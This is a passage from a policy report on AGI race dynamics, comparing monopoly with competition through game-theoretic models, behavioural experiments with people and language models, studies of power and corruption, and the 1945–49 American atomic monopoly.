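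There is also a critical number of firms below which a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain. Above that number, firms should expect AGI to leave them worse off, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

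A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that two firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each firm 200. If AGI works, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. Even a firm that was sure to win the race would expect 60 − 80 = −20, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while its rival continues expects −80, whereas a firm that stays in with an even chance of winning expects 30 − 80 = −50. Both firms therefore stay in, although both would be better off if neither did.

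The effect of limiting firms' resources also depends on how many firms there are. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can improve welfare in some circumstances, as can binding commitments and a cautious public project that competes with the private ones.

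Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. Each suffers the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, whoever causes it, so *D* cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. However large the catastrophe, it doesn't make either player wait. Tan finds that a larger *D* expands the "suicide region", the conditions under which both deploy at an expected loss.

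The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, a player who waited would avoid some of the catastrophe, and its size would matter again. Tan's two remedies change the payoffs instead. One makes a developer liable for 2*D*, the combined loss to both players, and the other makes the winner share the prize.

### What makes a lab accept a month of delay

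None of this shows how much safer a monopoly would be than two or three rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative estimates of the difference. He models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it outdoes the best human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs has its own computers, and their total power doubles every six months. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, to making AI more capable. It uses another 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

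Powerful AI poses a danger while it is in use, and this danger builds up month by month. Training a more powerful system adds a second danger, because nobody yet knows what its properties will be. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its results accumulate. Slowing down exposes people to each level of AI for longer, but it also means researchers know more by the time the next level arrives. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of knowing more outweighs the harm from longer exposure.

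He measures the danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, so that the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The "value of a month", *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the hazard. If *V* is 5% a month, an extra month takes 0.05 off *H*. In the main scenario, *V* is high when labs are moving fast and falls as they slow down. Each lab slows until *V* drops to a certain hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

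To find the hurdle, start with what a lab wants, which is to survive, to arrive early and to win. Gan writes its payoff as

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

Here *T* is the number of months the lab takes, and *r* is its monthly discount rate, or how much less it values something that comes a month later. (This is not the *r* used earlier in discussing the acceleration of AI research.) *B* is the lab's value if it survives without winning, Π is the extra commercial prize for the winner, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it.

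Now let one lab arrive a month earlier than it otherwise would, while the others stay where they are:

- The hazard rises by *V*/*N*, because one lab's research causes only one *N*th of the industry's hazard.
- The lab gains *r* by getting its money a month sooner.
- Its chance of the prize improves. A month's lead multiplies its odds against each rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how much the market rewards being early. If all the labs were level, this raises *p* by about *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). As a proportion of everything the lab has at stake, that is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value.

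The lab is indifferent when *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for a racing lab:

***V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π***

In the main scenario there are three labs, *r* is 0.25% a month (3% a year), *κ* is 0.075 and the prize is three times *B*, so *π* is 0.5. A month's lead raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33.3% to about 35%. This is worth 2.5% of what the lab has at stake, and getting the money sooner is worth another 0.25%. But the lab bears only a third of the hazard that waiting would remove, so it accepts a month of delay only if that removes at least 3 × 2.75% = 8.25% of hazard.

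The prize's share *π* falls as labs are added, because each new lab brings its own *B* into the industry. With two labs, *π* is 3/5 and the hurdle is 0.5% + 4.5% = 5.0% a month. With three, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. With four, *π* falls to 3/7, but each lab has three rivals to take the prize from, and the hurdle rises to 1.0% + 9.6% = 10.6%.

A rule that set the same research share for every lab would have a hurdle of only *r*, or 0.25% a month. No lab could gain a lead under such a rule, and whoever set it to maximise the labs' joint payoff would count all of the hazard instead of a third of it. The racing formula also gives *r* when *N* is 1, although Gan applies it only to two or more labs. In this model, the first rival therefore does the most harm, raising the hurdle by 4.75 percentage points, compared with 3.25 for the second rival and 2.4 for the third.

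| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

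### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% chance that three racing labs cause a catastrophe is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. The other rows follow from those choices. In a milder version he starts from 25% instead of 75%, and the common rule still removes most of the risk, bringing it down to 3.8%.

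The size of the benefit also depends on the model's assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger of all later AI by about 64%, even if AI has barely improved in the meantime. This may be too optimistic if people can only learn to control very advanced AI by studying it. If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

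The common rule in the last row comes close to a pause, because it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and lengthens the wait for AI from 18 months to almost six years. If the rule can delay AI by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, only slightly lower than with two labs racing freely. Getting rid of the competitors is therefore not enough, because somebody also has to be willing and able to wait for years.

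Labs race because they compete for the prize and because each counts only its own share of the hazard from its research, and each of these forces strengthens the other. If labs still counted only their own share but could not win the prize by being early, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If they still competed for the prize but counted all of the hazard from their own research, it would fall to 33%. A government might therefore reduce the risk a lot by weakening either force, without merging any labs. In the milder version, competition for the prize matters less and the failure to count the whole hazard matters more.

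### A common rule instead of a monopoly

Gan's model gives no reason to prefer a monopoly to a common rule, since both have the same hurdle. Outside the model, they differ because a common rule leaves several labs with their own experts, computers and customers, and those labs can still expose or resist one that tries to seize power.

A rule is harder to enforce, however. At the pace it sets, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.25%, but each lab would wait voluntarily only for a reduction of at least 8.3%. Every lab would therefore gain from secretly speeding up. A monopolist avoids this problem because it has no competitor that could cheat. A rule also poses a legal problem, because competition authorities are suspicious when competitors agree to hold back. Gan thinks they could distinguish an agreement about safety or the pace of research from one about prices, though he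 doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Voluntary restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same pace would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution can leave everyone better off. According to UChicago Harris, the firm's competitors should slow down in response. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, Π. When the labs are nearly level, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is a prize three times *B*, which is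 the value Gan uses.

Requiring more safety research is also a weak substitute for a speed limit. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Adding a common speed limit would reduce it to 4%. Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before because it covers safety controls but not speed.

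More surprisingly, he finds that labs would slow down if they all published their capability research immediately. Every discovery would help all labs equally, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring the danger closer for all of them, so each would weigh the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner. The condition becomes *V* = *r* again, and the labs voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

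This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, and a lab that keeps some research private still has a reason to race. Foreign rivals would also get the discoveries, which the model doesn't account for. So would anyone who wanted to use powerful AI as a weapon, which is why OpenAI's founders expected to publish less as they got closer to AGI. Full publication might end the race between labs but make the spread of dangerous capabilities much worse.

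### When rivals can see each other

Labs in Gan's model choose a speed only once, but real labs can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether two firms that can do this could slow down without government help, as Amodei had proposed that month. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 to 1. Safety improves at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at the lower rate *β* with its rival's.

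If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm slows down alone, it gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival goes on improving. What the firms do depends on how the rate of disaster from racing, *λ*, compares with these two amounts:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't keep up a permanent slowdown, because racing pays better than restraint even when they share it.
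- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a plan to race whatever happens breaks down, because a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't. The firms can sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between the two amounts, either can happen. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and slows down if it expects the other to follow.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Above 0.5, two selfish firms can keep AI progress at the pace of safety progress. Between 0.5 and 1, a believable signal that both intend to do so may be enough.

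This is almost the opposite of Tan's result, in which a worse catastrophe makes the race worse. The models differ on whether one player's restraint can change what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm has a reason to slow down because it can expect its rival to slow down too. Tan assumes that the rival keeps accelerating, in a race that is already under way and leaves the loser with almost nothing. Tan's assumption fits better in the last weeks before one side gains a decisive advantage, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits better in the years before that.

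Their firms must also be able to see what rivals are doing. If each firm's latest AI stays hidden until it is deployed some time later, firms in the middle range can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone notices. The ability to respond also reverses the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowing how close rivals are makes races more dangerous. That knowledge encourages teams to cut corners if they choose their precautions only once, but it helps them catch a cheat if they can respond to each other. The leading companies currently have unreleased models that their rivals can't measure, which makes this kind of restraint harder.

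In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) compare two rival firms with a monopolist. Each firm decides when to stop developing for good, and with two firms the danger ends only when both have stopped. The rivals never stop before a monopolist would. But if they can observe each other perfectly, they stop no later than the point where neither would gain by going further even if the other made no more progress.

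With one set of illustrative values from the paper, a monopolist stops after about 1.9 units of time, and two rivals stop by about 3.5. The chance that disaster has struck by then is about 44% for the monopolist and up to 78% for the rivals. The example shows that even a monopolist can take very large risks when they are profitable. It stops when the danger outweighs its own gain from continuing, which may be long after everyone else would want it to stop.

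Two rivals may race until disaster is certain if each finds out too slowly that the other has stopped. Each would like to stop, but whoever stops first falls behind while the danger continues. The same can happen if each thinks it likely enough that the other is irrational and will never stop.

States may reason the same way. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think losing control would be bad enough compared with losing the race, they pause out of self-interest. The worst situation is a near tie, in which a little corner-cutting might decide who wins. A country with a clear lead has more freedom to pause, though a laggard that fears losing more than catastrophe may keep going to try to catch up. A large lead could thus provide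 some of the safety of a monopoly while a rival still exists, but only if leaders believe in the danger.

### Competition over release dates and products

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the race to sell AI rather than the race to build it. The firms in the model have already built an AI and must decide whether to release it now or test it first. A firm that releases early gets more customers. It also finds out whether the AI is safe, and can withdraw it if not.

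Two competing firms may release AI too early or too late. They may release too early because each fears losing customers to the other. This is more likely when being first brings a large advantage, and when the firms' systems are similar, because then it is more likely that both are safe and the first to release gains more. If the systems are so alike that one firm's experience will show whether the other's is safe, each may instead wait for the other to take the risk. As the chance that the AI is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When it is higher still, both test before releasing anything, as they would if they were working together.

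A monopolist has no reason to hurry or to wait for another firm's experiment. But its timing is best for society only if the harm to others, divided by the harm the firm must pay for, equals the benefit to customers divided by the firm's profit. If customers gain as much as the firm earns, the firm should have to pay for half of the harm. If it paid for only a tenth, it would release too early unless customers gained at least nine times its profit. Even a monopolist that calculates perfectly could well release too early, because it may not have to pay for enough of the harm.

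Competition can make products safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency with a safer chatbot has fewer accidents to pay for, so it can lower its prices and take business from the others. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. But the provider may spend too little, because it receives only part of the value of a safer model.

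This is relevant to Forethought's idea of a central project that would build one base model and let several companies adapt it. The companies would have good reasons to compete on safety, but the project might neglect the base model they all depended on.

In Gan's model, the chance to take business from rivals makes labs move faster, but in Tsoy's it makes firms safer. The results differ because a travel agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, while a catastrophe harms everyone. Tsoy considers only minor failures, and Choi and colleagues consider only releases that a firm can reverse, so neither result offers much reassurance about loss of control. Competition may well give the public more reliable chatbots while also raising the risk of disaster.

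### How much abuse would cancel the gain

The models are about accidents, and none of them includes a winner who abuses its power. Armstrong and colleagues' model comes closest because it includes enmity between competitors, which could represent fear of what a rival would do if it won. More enmity leads competitors to cut more corners on safety, so credible limits on the winner's power would also make the race safer.

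One can still calculate how likely abuse would have to be to outweigh the safety gain from a monopoly. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not one of Gan's results. It assumes that a monopolist would follow the common-rule path, that rivals would never abuse their power, and that abuse by a monopolist would be just as bad as a catastrophe.

In the first scenario, three rivals have a 75% chance of a terrible outcome. The monopolist has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and in the other 94% of cases it abuses its power with probability *a*. Monopoly and competition are equally dangerous when 0.06 + 0.94*a* = 0.75, which gives *a* ≈ 73%. In the milder scenario the equation is 0.038 + 0.962*a* = 0.25, so *a* ≈ 22%.

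Someone who accepted the first scenario should prefer the monopolist even if it was more likely than not to become a tyrant. In the second, a one-in-four chance of tyranny would be too high. The case for a monopoly depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. The break-even chance of abuse can never be higher than the risk from racing, since a monopolist can't remove more risk than there is. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%. If racing carried a 10% risk, a monopolist that removed all of that risk would be preferable only if its chance of abusing its power was below 10%.

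The answer also depends on how bad abuse would be. If it were half as bad as a catastrophe, the break-even chance of abuse in the milder scenario would double to 44%. In the first scenario, abuse would not cancel the gain even if it were certain. A dictatorship that people eventually overthrew might be much less than half as bad as human extinction, while a permanent and cruel one might be worse than extinction. If the rivals might abuse their power too, the monopolist could be somewhat more dangerous and still break even.

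The break-even figure depends as much on what a monopoly is compared with as on these judgements. In the first scenario, it falls from 73% to 50% if the alternative is two racing labs instead of three. It falls to zero if the alternative is a common rule that works, because the monopolist would be no safer and any chance of abuse would make monopoly more dangerous.

The example also assumes that the monopolist is patient, which makes monopoly look safer. The monopolist's hurdle in Gan's model is its own discount rate, which he sets at 3% a year. A monopolist that discounted the future at 0.75% a month, or 9% a year, would run a 12% risk of catastrophe instead of 6%. At 2.75% a month, the risk would be 33%. A chief executive who wanted to see the results in his lifetime, or a president with an election coming, could easily be that impatient. A monopolist that wrongly believed its AI was safe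 might not slow down at all, and there would be no rival laboratory to point out the mistake.

Foreign rivals could also make a merger less worthwhile. If China had a project of similar strength, merging every American developer would still leave two competitors. With Gan's figures for two labs, the risk of catastrophe would be 53%, compared with 75% for three racing labs, and the break-even chance of abuse would fall from 73% to 47%. If the American monopolist could gain at most a year before China caught up, the risk of catastrophe might be closer to 47%, the figure for the common rule with a one-year limit.

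Two states might also race harder than two companies, because a losing company can still sell its second-best product, while a state might fear losing its independence. If the loser would be left with nothing, *B* is zero and *π* is 1, and the hurdle for two competitors becomes 2*r* + *κ*, or 8.0% a month. That is nearly the same as the 8.3% hurdle for three companies racing for an ordinary commercial prize. The United States would then have given up competition at home and gained almost no extra time for safety.

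## Experiments on racing and on unchecked power

Some experimenters have put people in a race that rewards cutting corners, to see whether they behave as the economic models predict. Others have given one person control of other people's money and counted how often that person took too much.

### People in an idealised AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them up as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a company one step forward and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points straight away:

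| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only the winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. This risk was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

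In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, she wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 27 points when the maximum risk is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. At these two levels of risk, each player gains by choosing Unsafe once if the other stays with Safe, but both do worse if they always choose Unsafe than if they always choose Safe. This is not true when the maximum risk is 10%, because two players who always choose Unsafe can then expect 61 points each, slightly more than they would earn by always choosing Safe.

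Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected participants' taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict how recklessly they played, but it didn't. Even the difference between 10% and the higher risks is uncertain, because the researchers added the 10% group later. About 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the two groups may have differed in more than the risk they faced.

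The players seem to have paid more attention to each other than to the risk. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and it may partly reflect pairs in which both players happened to be reckless. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

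The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and this result was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. After rounds in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Recklessness also tends to put players ahead, so it is hard to tell how being ahead affects their choices. The experiment gives better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than that falling behind makes them reckless.

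The game can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival. A lone developer could have won the prize without taking any risk. The game also leaves out the main danger in the economic models, that one company's catastrophe hurts everybody, because a reckless winner could lose only her own earnings.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56%.

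GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied much more than most of the models did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening moves into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fitted three cautious ones. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which roughly matches theory. In an evolutionary model of the game, where higher-earning strategies spread, Unsafe play falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%, whereas people played Unsafe equally often at both risk levels.

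The models also differed in what they responded to. Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's choices. Describing the company's executive in the instructions as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let AI make its safety decisions might therefore get whatever attitude to risk it asked for.

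Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races between three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models. These are the shares of moves that were Unsafe:

| | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe far more often in these larger races than in its two-player games, where it averaged about 55%, but the comparison isn't fair because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts. If everyone played Safe, each company earned 0.33 points a round in a race of three but lost 0.2 points a round in a race of five. These results therefore can't show the effect of adding one competitor, and they are even weaker evidence about the effect of removing the last one.

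Being behind did not have a consistent effect either. With no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its moves when leading and 33% when last. When its instructions made it more willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. GPT-5.4-nano played about the same in every position.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 17% of questions about expected payoffs. A model can make sensible-looking moves without being able to work out their expected payoffs.

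### Leaders with more power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether power corrupts by letting students divide real money. In their first experiment, they took 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and the followers had no say. A leader could accept the default division, give up a little to help the followers, or take 50 extra points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Half of the leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. Both kinds of power made leaders more likely to choose a selfish option:

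| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, everyone first voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. After the fifth decision, 72 of them received two more followers, and after the tenth, those 72 could also choose the very selfish option. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness in the vote, 81% of those with extra power later chose it at least once, compared with 53% of the others. Leaders with honest personalities started out less selfish, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. The effect was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

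These leaders may have been responding to better opportunities rather than changing in character. The fourth option gave them three times the extra gain of the ordinary selfish one. Having three followers also spread the harm, so each lost 20 points instead of 60 for the same gain to the leader. The controller of a very powerful AI would probably also have more to gain and more people to spread the harm over, so the experiment could be relevant even if power didn't change the leaders' morals.

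Even the least powerful leaders were unchecked, since their followers could not refuse, leave or retaliate. The experiment therefore compares small amounts of unchecked power with larger ones. It shows that people with no rivals to fear can still behave badly, which is some evidence against the idea that security makes rulers kind. But a student who wants another $10 is in a very different position from a ruler who already has everything money can buy.

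Later work supports only part of the result. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues varied the same two kinds of power in *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019). Leaders with more options again behaved more selfishly. Having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, but the evidence that it worsened their behaviour was only suggestive.

Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, found no corrupting effect when they assigned power at random. In one study, 141 students became either managers or assistants, and the managers were slightly less inclined to excuse unethical behaviour. In another, 178 working adults wrote about a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them, then reported how many puzzles they had solved, for a small bonus. Those who had written about having power did not cheat significantly more. The studies suggest that feeling powerful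 isn't enough to make people dishonest, but they don't directly contradict Bendahan and colleagues, because neither let people use their power to take money from others.

Kim and Guinote think that powerful people may be less honest because domineering people seek power. In their two surveys of workers, supervisors were more domineering than other employees and broke more rules. The link between power and rule-breaking was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for personality. But the link shrank by only about a sixth, so self-selection explains much less of it than the loss of significance suggests.

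### Small stakes, students and short games

The prize in the AI race was £2, and Kim and Guinote's puzzle-solvers could gain 10p for each extra puzzle they claimed. Bendahan and colleagues paid the leaders in their second experiment much more, about $59 on average, but nobody in any of these experiments could lose a company, a country or their life. Larger stakes would make the prize more tempting and the disaster more frightening, and it is hard to know which effect would be stronger. The figures of 56% for Unsafe moves and 78% for selfish leaders therefore don't show how often companies or governments would do the same.

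Because the leaders were assigned at random and had not sought their positions, the experiments can test whether power caused the selfishness. But real leaders usually seek power, and if domineering people are more likely both to reach the top and to cheat, experiments on ordinary students could make power look safer than it is. The experiments could also make it look more dangerous, because their leaders were anonymous, while a chief executive is watched by colleagues and journalists. We can also learn little from students playing alone about how a board or a cabinet would decide.

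Short games leave out much of what might make a race safer. Companies and states have years to inspect each other, build trust or negotiate a common rule, while the players in the AI race game had about nine moves and no way to talk. The games also leave out what might make power more dangerous. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment had their extra power for only ten decisions, too short a time to show what decades of it would do.

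### Monopoly and competition compared directly

Neither AI-race study tested a developer without rivals, and the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' study had no competitors. Economists have compared monopoly and competition directly in experiments on bribery. In *The Industrial Organization of Corruption* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2016), citizens applied for licences from officials who could demand a bribe on top of the fee. At first each citizen had to deal with one particular official, and then the officials had to compete.

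In *Corruption and competition among bureaucrats* (2020), Ryvkin and Serra reported that competition significantly reduced the bribes that officials demanded, whether citizens dealt with them once or repeatedly. Competition reduced bribes less when the officials could talk to each other before setting their demands, but they couldn't keep colluding for long.

However, more competitors did not always help. In *Is More Competition Always Better?* (2019), Ryvkin and Serra found that adding officials made no difference to bribes when it was expensive to search for an official who charged less, and raised bribes when searching was cheap. Having some alternative may therefore matter more than having many. In Gan's model of AI development, the first rival also adds the most to the pressure to race, so the same rival could do the most both to prevent abuse and to start a race.

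Soraperra, Köbis and colleagues, in *A market for integrity*, compared two ways to stop teachers from taking bribes. Raising their salaries had little or no effect. Paying them a piece rate, which created a market and gave students more power, reduced bribery substantially. This is a little more evidence that making powerful people better off does less to prevent abuse than giving others alternatives. But these markets work only if the person in charge needs customers, and a developer with a decisive strategic advantage might not need them.

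Competition between officials is also much safer than competition between armies. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired players for thirteen rounds in which they could earn money, buy "rockets" and attack each other. A player with more rockets could wipe out all of the other's past earnings and 90% of their future earnings, and would then be safe for good. If both had the same number of rockets, an attack destroyed both. Attackers paid to attack and took nothing from their victims, so the only sensible reason to attack was fear.

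When one player started with half a rocket, so that the two could never be equal, attacks became much more common. This suggests that a narrow lead could be more dangerous than equality, because the leader can win now but may lose that chance later. Abbink and colleagues also found fewer attacks when players could not see each other's rockets, since an attacker could not be sure of winning. Trade between the players also reduced the risk of attack. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms restrain themselves more easily when they can see each other's progress. Openness may help rivals agree on a slower pace, but it may also let the stronger one see when it is safe to attack.

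In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink and colleagues had a declining power choose between accepting a rising power's offer and fighting while it was still relatively strong. The declining power fought less often when it expected to lose less strength, and when the rising power could commit itself in advance. Wars were also rarer when players could communicate or met repeatedly. A country that expected to lose a monopoly on powerful AI would face a similar choice, as the United States did when it expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb.

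## What the American atomic monopoly achieved, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly began with a test in New Mexico in July 1945 and ended with a Soviet test in August 1949. The United States used two bombs against Japan, which surrendered within a week of the second. American leaders then hoped that having more bombs would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, but it mostly became more difficult.

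### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

On 6 August 1945 an American B-29 bomber dropped a uranium bomb with the force of 16,000 tons of TNT (16 kilotons) on Hiroshima. Three days later another B-29 ran into problems at its original target, Kokura, and dropped a 21-kiloton plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation's *A Brief Description* (2014) puts the deaths by the end of 1945 at more than 110,000 in Hiroshima and more than 70,000 in Nagasaki. The two cities' estimates are higher, at about 140,000 and 74,000, or roughly 40% and 30% of the people present.

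According to minutes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of American records, a committee under Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, agreed in May 1945 that the best target would be an important war factory closely surrounded by workers' houses. The final order named four possible cities for the first bomb and directed the air force to drop more as soon as they were ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, expected to have more than ten bombs by the end of November.

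Japan had no atomic bomb to retaliate with, which probably made it easier for the United States to decide to use its own. It is hard to say how much easier, because American bombers had already burned down much of urban Japan with ordinary bombs. The historian Barton Bernstein finds that President Harry Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the new weapon. The historian Michael Gordin explained in a talk at the Carnegie Council that what Soviet physicists knew about the Americans was that they had used the bomb twice, against an enemy that didn't have one.

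Historians still disagree about whether the bombs ended the war. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August, between the two bombings, and Emperor Hirohito decided to surrender on the night of the 9th. Sadao Asada emphasises the shock of the bombs. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks it was the Soviet invasion that changed Japanese policy, and Richard Frank calls the invasion significant but not decisive. American leaders had expected Soviet entry to have a large effect. The Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision* quotes Truman's diary for 17 July, in which he predicted that Japan would be finished once Stalin joined the war.

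Whichever view is right, Japan was already losing badly, so its surrender is weak evidence of what nuclear threats could get from the Soviet Union, which had just won a war and had the largest army in Europe.

### An arsenal too small for its war plans

Figures that the US Department of Energy (1993) declassified show that the American arsenal stayed tiny for years. The last column of the table compares the arsenal with what the air force requested in September 1945 and with the later war plans that Battle (2026) describes in *Atomic Cowboys*.

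| Year | Bombs in the arsenal | Total yield (megatons) | Bombs that planners wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | At least 123 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | – |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 34 (plan Broiler) |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | At least 70 (plan Halfmoon) |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 147 (plan Trojan), then 220 (plan Offtackle) |

Throughout the monopoly, the average American bomb had a yield of 20 to 25 kilotons, only a little more than the Nagasaki bomb. The United States did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1952.

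Getting these bombs to their targets was a bigger problem than making them. The political scientist Paul Avey estimates in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, all from one unit in Roswell, New Mexico. Battle gives a lower figure of 22 for 1947. The bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States, so they would have had to fly from Britain, Egypt or Okinawa, where few runways were long enough. Air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions.

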